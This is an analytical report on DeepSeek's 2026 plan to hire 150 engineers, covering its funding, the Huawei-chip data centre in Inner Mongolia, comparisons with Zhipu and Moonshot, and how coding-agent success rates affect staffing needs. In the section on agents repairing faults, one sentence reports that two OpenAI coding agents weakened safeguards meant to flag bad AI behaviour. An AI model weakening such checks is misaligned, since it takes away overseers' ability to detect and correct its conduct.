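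DeepSeek also faces strong competition for staff. AI jobs rose from 2.78% to 22.03% of openings in China's "new economy", according to a report on January to April 2026 by the professional network Maimai. Sina Finance columnist Weilai Zhuangbeiku (未来装备库, 2026) cited the figures in *DeepSeek全部门翻倍招人，AI人才缺口真这么大吗？*. Experienced server-side engineers can work in many industries, so they may be easier to find than specialists in training models. But DeepSeek also wants them to be skilled with agents, so fewer will qualify.

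### How many of the jobs has DeepSeek filled?

No public count shows how many of the 150 positions DeepSeek had filled by early December. Ifeng Tech reported in October that the company was expanding rapidly but gave no numbers.

DeepSeek kept advertising jobs after Cui's post. QbitAI reported another call for DSec engineers about three weeks later, so DeepSeek had probably not filled all its places on that team by the end of September. In November, it was looking for staff for its office and computer-use agent teams. According to Weilai Zhuangbeiku, applicants needed long experience with existing agents and a basic understanding of how engineers train models. These advertisements don't show how fast the company is growing, because a new one can mean either that earlier jobs are still vacant or that DeepSeek has filled them and wants more people.

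### Comparison with Zhipu and Moonshot AI

With 1,000 people, DeepSeek would be about as large as Zhipu, a Chinese developer of large language models. Zhipu reported 883 employees in its 2025 prospectus, according to Baijing Lab, which also cited an outside estimate of about 1,000 for 2026. TMTPost gave 938 for the end of 2025. The prospectus figure is more reliable than any recent count for DeepSeek, because a company has to describe its workforce when it offers shares to the public. Zhipu has grown much more slowly than DeepSeek plans to, by about 13% from the prospectus figure to the 2026 estimate.

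Baijing Lab reported that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had a team of about 300 people that had not grown even after the Kimi K3 model became very popular. A Chinese company can therefore produce a successful model without hiring many more people. But Moonshot may have fewer users to serve or rent more of its systems, so its size does not show that DeepSeek could manage with 300.

The leading American companies are much larger. TMTPost reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and Anthropic about 2,500. With 1,000 people, DeepSeek would be 22% of OpenAI's size and 40% of Anthropic's, or less if those companies have grown since.

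### What growth could do to a flat organisation

DeepSeek has had almost no hierarchy. LabIndex described its research team as having only two levels, Liang and everyone else. Liang attended every team's meetings, and most weekly meetings were open to members of other teams. The person who spoke to Jiang said more than a hundred people could share one technical document and see what everyone was working on.

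This arrangement has helped good ideas advance quickly. TMTPost gave the example of multi-head latent attention, a method that reduces the memory a model needs for its intermediate results. The method began as a young researcher's own idea, and DeepSeek soon provided people and computing power to develop it after seeing its promise.

A small team also depends heavily on each member. KrASIA reports that at least five important researchers have left since the second half of 2025. Guo Daya, the first author of the R1 paper, joined ByteDance, and Luo Fuli, who contributed to the earlier V2 model, now leads Xiaomi's model team. LabIndex saw no mass departure, and only ten of the nearly 300 V4 contributors, about 3%, are former employees. But if only one or two people understand a system, losing one can delay work for months. With more engineers, DeepSeek could have several people who know each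 system.

More staff would also make it easier to deal with faults at night. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Covering ten systems that each need their own specialist would take 42 people. LabIndex reported that most DeepSeek employees went home between 6 and 7 p.m. Those hours may suit research, but they leave most of them away overnight, when the chatbot failed on 30 March.

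Liang's role would be the hardest to preserve as DeepSeek grows. If the company had 200 people in teams of ten, Liang could spend an hour with each team in 20 hours a week. With 1,000 people, that would take 100 hours, so Liang would have to see most teams less often or appoint managers. Managers could settle many questions sooner than a founder with little time, but a researcher with an unusual idea might have to convince two or three people instead of one.

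Newcomers would also make up much of the company. If DeepSeek doubled in size, it would have one newcomer for each existing employee, and if it grew from 200 to 1,000 people, it would have four. DeepSeek says it gives new people the most important tasks straight away, which is easier when experienced colleagues have time to check their work. Engineers with several years of experience need less teaching, but many will come from companies with deadlines and formal performance reviews, and LabIndex described DeepSeek as having neither.

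Chinese commentators mostly saw the expansion as necessary but difficult. In *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走*, Zimubang (字母榜, 2026) argued that a small research team cannot run a platform with so many users by itself, and that DeepSeek needed to catch up in product development, operations and administration. Baijing Lab thought the growth would test Liang's management ability as well as his technical judgement.

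DeepSeek could try to keep its research team small and put most new staff in a separate engineering organisation with its own managers. That would protect how the researchers work, but DeepSeek wants engineers who work closely with researchers and spot their difficulties unprompted. Engineers who had to go through managers to reach a researcher would notice fewer of those difficulties.

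## What money and computing power stand behind the expansion?

DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 and reportedly at least 100 billion yuan more in a second round that closed in November. Hiring 150 engineers costs little compared with these sums. The larger expense is computing power, above all a data centre that DeepSeek is reportedly building in Inner Mongolia.

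### The first funding round

Until June, DeepSeek's money came from Liang's hedge fund. The new funding valued the company at more than $50 billion, making it China's most valuable AI start-up, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). The financial site East Money put the total raised at about 51 billion yuan and listed the largest contributions in *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (东方财富网, 2026).

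| Investor | Reported contribution (billion yuan) | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | About 20 | 39% |
| Tencent, the internet company behind WeChat | About 10 | 20% |
| Battery maker CATL and related funds | About 5 | 10% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | About 1 | 2% |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith, IDG Capital and others | About 15 (the remainder) | 29% |

Although this was DeepSeek's first outside funding, Liang supplied nearly two-fifths of it himself. The other investors put in about 31 billion yuan.

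The investors also reportedly received no voting rights and accepted a five-year lock-up that bars them from selling their shares before 2031. If so, they have little formal power to make DeepSeek put quick profits ahead of research. Their main leverage is that DeepSeek may want more money from them, as it did within three months.

### The second round

In early September, Liu Xiaojie reported market talk that DeepSeek wanted 50 billion yuan in a second funding round, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan before the new money. The company increased its target to 80 billion yuan and then to about 100 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The last reported figure was 105.5 billion yuan.

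Company registration records made the investors' names public. On 19 November, National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026) reported in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that DeepSeek's operating company had a new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. The partnership had just gained 31 partners, the investors in the second round.

Tencent and funds backed by CATL were again the largest investors, each contributing about 9.6% of the round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. The state-owned phone operator China Mobile and a company linked to Citic Securities each contributed around 7.7%. Other investors include the phone maker Vivo, the appliance maker Midea, the carmaker Geely and the memory chip designer GigaDevice. East Money noted that state funds played a much larger part than in June.

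The records do not include the amount raised or the valuation, the two figures that made headlines. Both figures come from unnamed people involved in the deal, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New partners in Hangzhou Chengyan | 31 | Registration records |
| Hangzhou Chengyan's stake in DeepSeek | 17.3% | Registration records |
| DeepSeek's registered capital | Up from about 16.5 million to 19.9 million yuan | Registration records |
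| Registered contributions to Hangzhou Chengyan | 3.44 billion yuan | Registration records |
| Amount raised | 100 to 105.5 billion yuan | Unnamed sources |
| Valuation after the round | About 615.5 billion yuan | Unnamed sources |

The registered contributions are about 3% of the reported amount. The reports could still be accurate, because investors in a fast-growing company normally pay far more for their shares than the sum on the register.

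At a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, the 17.3% stake in DeepSeek is worth about 106 billion yuan, which is close to the highest reported amount. This shows only that the valuation and the amount are consistent with each other, since investors who paid 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 289 billion would also own 17.3%. The main reason to believe the larger figures is that Reuters, Bloomberg and several Chinese newspapers all reported amounts of about 100 billion yuan.

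If the figures are right, DeepSeek was worth about 510 billion yuan before the new money, almost the same as in the September plan. It raised twice as much by selling more shares at nearly the same price per share.

The two rounds together brought in more than 150 billion yuan. East Money also mentioned reports that DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a stock market listing and may apply in 2027, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this either.

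### What DeepSeek wants the money for

Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) listed model training, computing infrastructure and recruitment as three uses for the second round, citing a report in Shanghai Securities News. DeepSeek did not comment. The article described computing power as the central priority but gave no breakdown of the money.

An industry analyst quoted in the same article believed DeepSeek was already training models with more than 2 trillion parameters. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to have between 5 and 8 trillion in 2027. A model that size needs 2.5 to 4 times as much memory as a 2-trillion-parameter model just to hold its parameters, and more computation to train.

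### The data centre at Ulanqab

In April, DeepSeek advertised for senior staff in the city of Ulanqab to manage a data centre project from the start of construction to daily operation, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026). The company has not announced a data centre.

Citing people familiar with the project, Bloomberg reported in July that DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia would probably have a capacity of one gigawatt. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*, which relayed the report, put the site about 350 km from Beijing, with part of it in operation by the end of 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* gave a slightly later opening, in late 2027 or early 2028. It attributed the location to Eastern Data, Western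 Compute, a national programme that is moving computing to western regions, where electricity is cheaper.

On 7 September, the day Cui advertised the 150 jobs, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) relayed another Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, Huawei's newest, as part of the site's eventual capacity. DeepSeek reportedly intended to use the chips for inference and had no plans to train models on them.

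Neither company had commented by 8 September, and neither appears to have confirmed the order since. It isn't clear whether DeepSeek has signed a contract, but it already runs live traffic on Ascend chips, so a larger order would be a natural next step.

DeepSeek has also given its own reason for expanding. CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reported that DeepSeek blamed a shortage of advanced chips for limits on its V4-Pro service and expected to cut the price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrived in volume.

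### When could the chips arrive?

Huawei planned to release the 950DT chip in the last quarter of 2026. Its output that year may be limited to the low hundreds of thousands of units, because advanced memory is scarce and other customers want the chip too. DeepSeek's order could therefore take more than a year to fill, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160000 Huawei chips to power AI push*.

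The research group Epoch AI's central estimate was that Huawei could get enough memory to make about 320,000 of its 950DT chips in 2026, with 80,000 of those depending on smuggled memory. DeepSeek's order would take half of the 320,000.

A delivery time of more than a year fits the site's reported opening. If Huawei started deliveries at the end of 2026, the last of the 160,000 chips would arrive in or shortly before 2028, when the first part of the data centre should be running.

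### How much power would they need?

According to Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications*, a cabinet holds 64 of the chips and has a 100-kilowatt power supply. DeepSeek would need 2,500 cabinets, which could draw up to 250 megawatts, a quarter of the planned gigawatt. Cooling and network equipment would add to that total.

A calculation based on older machines gives a similar result. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* put the power consumption of 16,000 chips in Huawei's previous system at about 23 megawatts. At that rate, 160,000 chips would use about 230 megawatts.

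Huawei joins the cabinets into larger units called SuperPoDs, each with 8,192 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* described a unit as 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets on 1,000 square metres. DeepSeek's order would fill about 20 of these units and cover nearly three football pitches.

The cluster would be much less powerful than one with the same number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI calculated that a 950DT does arithmetic at about half the speed of an H100, so the whole order would match about 80,000 H100s. Huawei's own data centre in Inner Mongolia now has roughly that capacity, at 81,000 H100 equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Another company's campus in Ulanqab, possibly used by ByteDance, already has 123,000, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026).

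### What a move from Nvidia to Huawei requires

To run a model on a different make of chip, engineers can keep its parameters but have to change the software that does the calculations.

Most AI developers write that software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Peddie wrote in *Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor* that CANN and a related Huawei program provide kernels, graph optimisation and scheduling.

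- A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) A fast kernel suits the sizes of the chip's memory and arithmetic units, so engineers have to rewrite it for a new design.
- Graph optimisation combines several operations into one. If two steps follow each other, the chip can pass the result on directly and save a trip to memory.
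- Scheduling decides which part of the chip works on what, so that one part does not wait for another.

Engineers must also divide the model differently. At one byte per parameter, V4.1-Flash takes up 552 GB. The 950DT is usually listed with 144 GB of memory, so the model would fit on four chips. But Huawei's specification for the cabinet lists only 96 GB per chip, which would require at least six. Using more chips increases the communication between them, which engineers have to overlap with computation to limit delays.

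Finally, they have to check the answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently, and over a reply of several thousand tokens a small difference can make the model choose another word and continue differently. The team would compare the two versions on thousands of tasks before moving customers across.

DeepSeek has already done much of this work. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report that the company spent months rewriting parts of V4's code with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer. Little of this work appears in the September advertisement. It fits better with the compiler and supercomputing jobs DeepSeek advertised in June, although the API engineers would have to send requests to both kinds of machine.

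Inference is the easier half of the move because writing a reply depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. For each output token, V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion parameters, or 16 GB. The 950DT reads 4,000 GB a second, so reading the parameters takes about 4 milliseconds. The chip can do the arithmetic, about 32 billion operations, in 0.03 milliseconds. With a single request, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so faster ones would hardly help. Batching many requests narrows the gap between reading time and arithmetic time, but memory often remains the limit. The 950DT's memory is about as fast as the H100's, so for this work it comes much closer to the H100 than its arithmetic speed suggests.

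Training involves far more arithmetic per memory read than inference does, and Tech Buzz China judged that Nvidia's advantage is greatest in training. This probably explains why DeepSeek does not plan to train on the new chips. The order may also be temporary, since The Next Web mentioned reports that DeepSeek is developing its own inference chip with the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

### How US rules affect the plan

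The United States bans the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent them in data centres abroad, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

DeepSeek can still put Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia under the rule, which makes that plan more attractive because renting Nvidia chips overseas is now less dependable. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported that the Chinese government had added to the pressure when it told companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, where the new rule applies.

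The greater risk for DeepSeek is in training, since the Huawei order would not replace its Nvidia chips there. How much the rule on renting hurts depends on whether DeepSeek trains abroad, and it has not published where it trains its current models. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* relayed a claim by unnamed sources that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips out of foreign data centres and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. The rule would not affect chips already in the country.

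Older US controls could indirectly delay the Ulanqab site. They limit Huawei's access to foreign memory and the machines that make advanced chips, and memory is the bottleneck in producing the 950DT.

### What 150 engineers cost in comparison

Press reports don't give the pay for the 150 jobs. The nearest figure is for the construction and technical jobs at Ulanqab, where CnTechPost reported pay of up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month, or 360,000 yuan a year. That figure is a poor guide to the pay of experienced software engineers in Beijing, and it excludes bonuses, shares, insurance and office space.

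If each engineer costs 1.5 million yuan a year in total, a deliberately high estimate, 150 engineers would cost 225 million yuan a year, or 0.45% of the 50-billion-yuan funding round in June.

The chips cost far more. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026) cited a Reuters report that Huawei was asking more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000, or 134,000 yuan. The table uses both prices. Its electricity figure is based on the assumption that the chips draw their full 250 megawatts all year at 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

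| Item | Approximate cost (billion yuan) | Compared with 150 engineers for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 150 engineers for a year | 0.225 | 1 |
| Electricity for 160,000 chips for a year | 0.9 | 4 times |
| 160,000 chips at Epoch AI's assumed price | 21 | 95 times |
| 160,000 chips at the price Reuters reported | 40 | 178 times |
| A complete one-gigawatt site | 255 | Over 1,100 times |

The last row uses the cost of the two other data centres in Inner Mongolia, about $38 million per megawatt of computing equipment based on Epoch AI's figures. DeepSeek's site would cost less if the gigawatt includes cooling. But even if a sixth of the power went to cooling, the site would cost over 200 billion yuan, more than both funding rounds together. DeepSeek would have to build in stages, borrow, raise more money or let another company own part of the site.

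The chips last several years, so it is fairer to compare yearly costs. Spread over five years, 40 billion yuan is 8 billion a year, about 36 times the yearly cost of the engineers. If the engineers' pay were twice what is assumed here, the chips would still cost about 18 times as much.

DeepSeek may not need investors' money for the salaries. Liang told investors that revenue was running at $1 billion a year, according to a September report that China Daily relayed. The salaries, at 225 million yuan, would take about 3% of that.

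Expensive chips also make good engineers more valuable. If better software got 3% more work out of the 160,000 chips, it would save about 240 million yuan a year, slightly more than the 150 engineers would cost. Many of the engineers would work on DSec or internal tools and have no direct effect on these chips, so the gain would have to come mainly from those working on the API and online services.

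## Why hire 150 engineers when AI agents write code?

According to Long, DeepSeek expects applicants to use agents heavily every day and to produce reliable code with them even in fields where they have no direct experience. It also expects them to be wary of what agents propose, and to catch and correct illogical or misdirected solutions in time. Zhidx called skill with agents a hard requirement in its headline.

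Working in unfamiliar fields matters because a fault in a large system usually involves more than one speciality. A network specialist might trace a delay in DSec to its storage software. An agent can write the fix, but the engineer still has to work out which test would prove that it is safe.

Faulty solutions can also look good. Suppose an agent speeds up the API's check of customers' accounts by making the software remember each balance for ten minutes. The API passes every test, but customers who run out of credit can keep sending requests for up to ten minutes without paying. An engineer who understands billing would shorten the interval or make the software look up low balances every time. The Batch's *GLM-5.3’s Exploits, AI Models and Hardware Speed Up, DeepSeek’s New Agent Harness* argued that people need to understand software fundamentals even when an agent writes all their code,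 since otherwise they may not know which trade-offs exist.

DeepSeek also wants one of the teams to explore agents that diagnose faults. After a slowdown, such an agent might read the alerts, compare them with recent software changes and identify the most likely cause.

### How often do agents succeed without help?

OpenAI tracks how its own researchers use agents. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

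Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code.

OpenAI had described its method in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). An AI agent classified each task as a success or a failure, and the company left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. It measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some details may have changed.

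The 46% covers only tasks that researchers gave to agents, so agents did not do 46% of all research work. Researchers probably kept back many tasks that they expected an agent to get wrong. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out that the rise since March could come from better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, described the 25% as agents failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks, but a task that an agent cannot finish alone may still succeed with a hint from a person. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

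Serving code, which passes customers' requests to the model and returns the replies, is close to what DeepSeek's API engineers would write and is also part of the online services job. Such code is probably hard for agents because many faults appear only under heavy load. A program can pass a test with ten requests and stall with ten thousand, and an agent in a sandbox cannot easily create that much traffic. A training run gives clearer signals, such as a measurement that suddenly jumps, and a false alarm does little harm.

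Other jobs in the advertisement may suit agents better. OpenAI's staff reported that agents excelled at solving problems with internal research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This suggests that DeepSeek's plan for agents that diagnose faults is realistic, and that its research platform might need fewer support staff.

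Letting agents repair faults is riskier than letting them find faults, though, so a company that lets agents change its live systems needs people who can judge the changes. The Rundown AI described a case at Anthropic in which the company's model Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

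### How many engineers would still be needed?

A simple model shows how a company can need more engineers even though agents save a lot of labour. Suppose agents do 46% of the work, and checking it takes a fifth of the time saved. Engineers still do the other 54%, and checking adds 9.2% of the original labour, so each unit of work takes about 63% of the labour it took before.

If the amount of work triples, the company needs 3 × 0.63, or about 1.9 times as many engineers. In general:

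engineers needed = growth in work × (1 − share done by agents × (1 − share of saved time spent checking))

The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. A result below 1 means the company could manage with fewer engineers than it has.

| Share done by agents | Saved time spent checking | Growth in work | Engineers needed (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 20% | 3 times | 1.9 |
| 46% | None | 3 times | 1.6 |
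| 25% | 20% | 3 times | 2.4 |
| 79% | 20% | 3 times | 1.1 |
| 90% | 20% | 3 times | 0.8 |
| 46% | 20% | 1.5 times | 0.95 |

With agents doing 46% of the work, the company needs more engineers only if its total work grows by more than 58%. If the work triples, agents would have to do over 83% of it before the company could shrink the team. Spending less time checking the agents' work would not be enough on its own.

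The 37% saving is plausible. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That is an opinion about research teams, but it implies a similar saving.

The model overstates the labour that agents save because it counts checking only for work that succeeds. Engineers don't know in advance which solutions are sound, so they have to check them all. If every check takes a fifth of the time the task would have taken without agents, then at a 46% success rate each task still needs 74% of the labour it needed before. At the 25% rate for serving code, it needs 95%, so agents save almost no labour.

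The investor Tunguz cited a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 45% of developers reported that debugging AI-generated code took more time than writing the code themselves. The survey predates the agents of late 2026, so it is weak evidence about them.

The least certain assumption is the growth in work. Well-designed software can handle extra traffic without new code, so three times as many requests do not create three times as much engineering work. But Cui also wrote that there are a great many new directions, systems and requirements to work on, and those need new code.

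Agents also add to the work. In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, partly because they had more computing power. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. It does give an idea of the load on internal systems. If 100 programmers each run four agents, the build and test pipeline may have to handle changes from 400 agents at once.

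The model also leaves out the cost of agents. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October. An engineer in Beijing costs about $890 per working day, based on a generous estimate of 1.5 million yuan a year. DeepSeek would pay much less than list price to run its own models, but they would take up chips that it also needs for customers.

The model only partly supports a number as high as 150 for DeepSeek. Growing the group to 1.9 times its size would add 150 engineers if about 167 people already did this work. That is possible if DeepSeek had 500 employees in September, but unlikely if it had 200. If only 50 people did the work, adding 150 would quadruple the group, and the work would have to grow more than sixfold to justify it.

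But DeepSeek's existing engineers probably use agents already, so some of the saving has likely happened and cannot offset future growth. If all of it had already happened, tripling the work would take three times as many engineers.

### Could better agents make the hiring unnecessary?

Agents are improving so quickly that the result of this calculation could soon change. If the success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising by about 3.3 percentage points a month, as it did between March and October, it would pass 83% around September 2027. At that point, many of the new engineers would have been at DeepSeek for less than a year.

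Other evidence from 2026 points to rapid progress. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Rundown AI reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an article from the evaluation group METR, concluded that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

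A company could therefore reasonably stay small and wait. Moonshot AI had reportedly kept its team at about 300 people. New engineers also take time to train, and a larger team is harder to coordinate.

But DeepSeek has to keep its services running in the meantime, and progress may be slower on the work it needs most. In its September report, OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to limit further progress. Suppose half of a team's work is like monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half is like serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. Serving code then makes up about 78% of the work left for people, not counting time spent checking the agents' work. Even if agents did all the monitoring perfectly, the remaining work would shrink by only about a fifth.

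The engineers DeepSeek wants would also keep some of their value as agents improve, because someone who can set tasks for agents and judge the results in several fields can move to work that agents still do badly. If DeepSeek turns out to need fewer people, it can leave openings unfilled, which is much easier than dismissing staff. On this evidence, hiring some experienced engineers in 2026 was sensible, but the case for keeping 150 or more for several years is much weaker.

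### Is demand shifting towards experienced developers?

The best evidence on who loses work to AI comes from American payroll records. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP that run to June 2026. It finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people of similar age in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%, according to Politis' *AI Is Hitting Young Workers Hardest, Stanford Study Finds*, which added that the researchers found little sign of a comparable decline among experienced workers.

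Software development follows the same pattern. A policy brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reported that employment had fallen since 2022 for early-career software developers but had held steady or grown for older ones. Batycka's *Software Developer Jobs Have Dropped 20% Since 2022* cited a fall of nearly 20% among developers aged 22 to 25, from Stanford's 2026 AI Index. This figure and the 19% do not confirm each other, because this one is a fall in employment and the 19% is a gap between two groups.

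AI may not be the only cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made companies more careful about hiring, and ChatGPT was released late that year. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) argues that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. However, payroll records alone cannot show why an employer decided against hiring a graduate.

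DeepSeek's preference for two to ten years of experience mostly fits this evidence. People who start work at 22 to 25 have two years of experience at 24 to 27, so most of the engineers DeepSeek wants would be older than the group that is losing ground. Agents plausibly explain the preference, because they can now do many of the small, well-defined tasks companies used to give beginners, but judging their solutions takes experience.

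However, DeepSeek had other reasons to look for experienced people, such as the need to change systems that are in constant use. The American data also don't explain the upper end of the range, since older developers' employment held up well. If agents make experience more valuable, an engineer with 15 years of it should be at least as attractive as one with eight.

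## Does the hiring show that AI competition has moved from models to systems?

The hiring is weak evidence that AI competition has moved from models to systems. DeepSeek needs engineers, but many of them would help it build better models, and it has kept recruiting researchers. Even so, parts of the Global Times argument hold up well.

Chen Jing and Wang Peng made the argument in separate quotations in Tao's article. Put in order, its steps are:

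1. The abilities of the leading models are converging. Chen said the top Chinese and American models perform similarly on most tasks.
2. Customers therefore no longer ask whether a model can do a job. They compare how fast it responds, how reliably it stays available and how much it costs.
3. A company's advantage then lies in the systems that deliver its models. Chen pointed out that an outage can cost a business money once agents are part of its work, and Wang argued that engineering determines profit margins.
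4. Companies hire accordingly. Wang said that leading Chinese AI firms are tilting their hiring towards engineering and deployment, and Chen saw DeepSeek's all-engineering list as part of a clear turn in the industry.

The first three steps could be right even if DeepSeek had other reasons for its list, so each step needs evidence of its own.

### Do the leading models perform alike?

Overall rankings still show clear gaps between models. On 8 September, Liu Xiaojie reported that DeepSeek ranked 15th, with 36 points, on the Intelligence Index, a single score that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Three Chinese rivals ranked higher: Zhipu (7th), Moonshot's Kimi (9th) and Alibaba's Qwen (13th). American models held the first two places. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two days later, so the ranking is for a model it has since replaced.

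According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, the newest Kimi model is among the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. But in early December it also trailed the top closed models, by 11 to 12 points on the same index.

Other evaluators measure the gap by how many months earlier the best models reached the same level. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, did this for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The research group Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which also combines many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of that index to cybersecurity.

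| Comparison | Period | Average or estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 index points | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek's V4-Pro behind the best models | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 behind closed models in cybersecurity | 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

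Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gain takes about seven months. The lag in early 2026 was therefore between four and seven months, depending on the method.

Closed models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap measured in the spring may be out of date. The research group's newsletter of 11 November reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 158 for GPT-5.5 in the spring.

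A lag of a few months matters little for many tasks. If last spring's best model could already fix the online shop's shipping charge, the owner gains nothing from using a newer one for that job. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) made the best case for Chen's first step in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* They judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

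The gap between models widens again on hard tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of front-end code based on people's preferences, with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means that people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time. But K3 solved only about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models scored close to 90%.

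V4.1-Flash has a similar profile. Liu Xiaojie noted in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (2026) that it scored highest in DeepSeek's own comparison on tests of software engineering, cybersecurity and automation. It still trailed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on graduate-level science questions. The early outside tests that Franzen received suggested good value for money but not a clear lead in ability.

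Agents can also struggle with a long task even when every step is easy. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 97%, and a single mistake ruins a 40-step repair. The first model would finish 67% of its repairs (0.99^40) and the second 30% (0.97^40). Real agents often notice and correct their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller. But two models that seem equally good in a chat can still differ a lot as agents, and Chen's argument about outages and business losses is mainly about agents.

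Chen's claim about "most tasks" is plausible, then, but it doesn't follow that customers can treat the leading models as interchangeable.

### Do customers choose by speed, reliability and price?

Usage figures support Chen here. DeepSeek ranked 15th on the Intelligence Index in early September, yet Ifeng Tech reported that by late October its models had led OpenRouter's weekly usage ranking for three weeks. Developers can switch models easily on OpenRouter, and many evidently chose one that was cheap and good enough.

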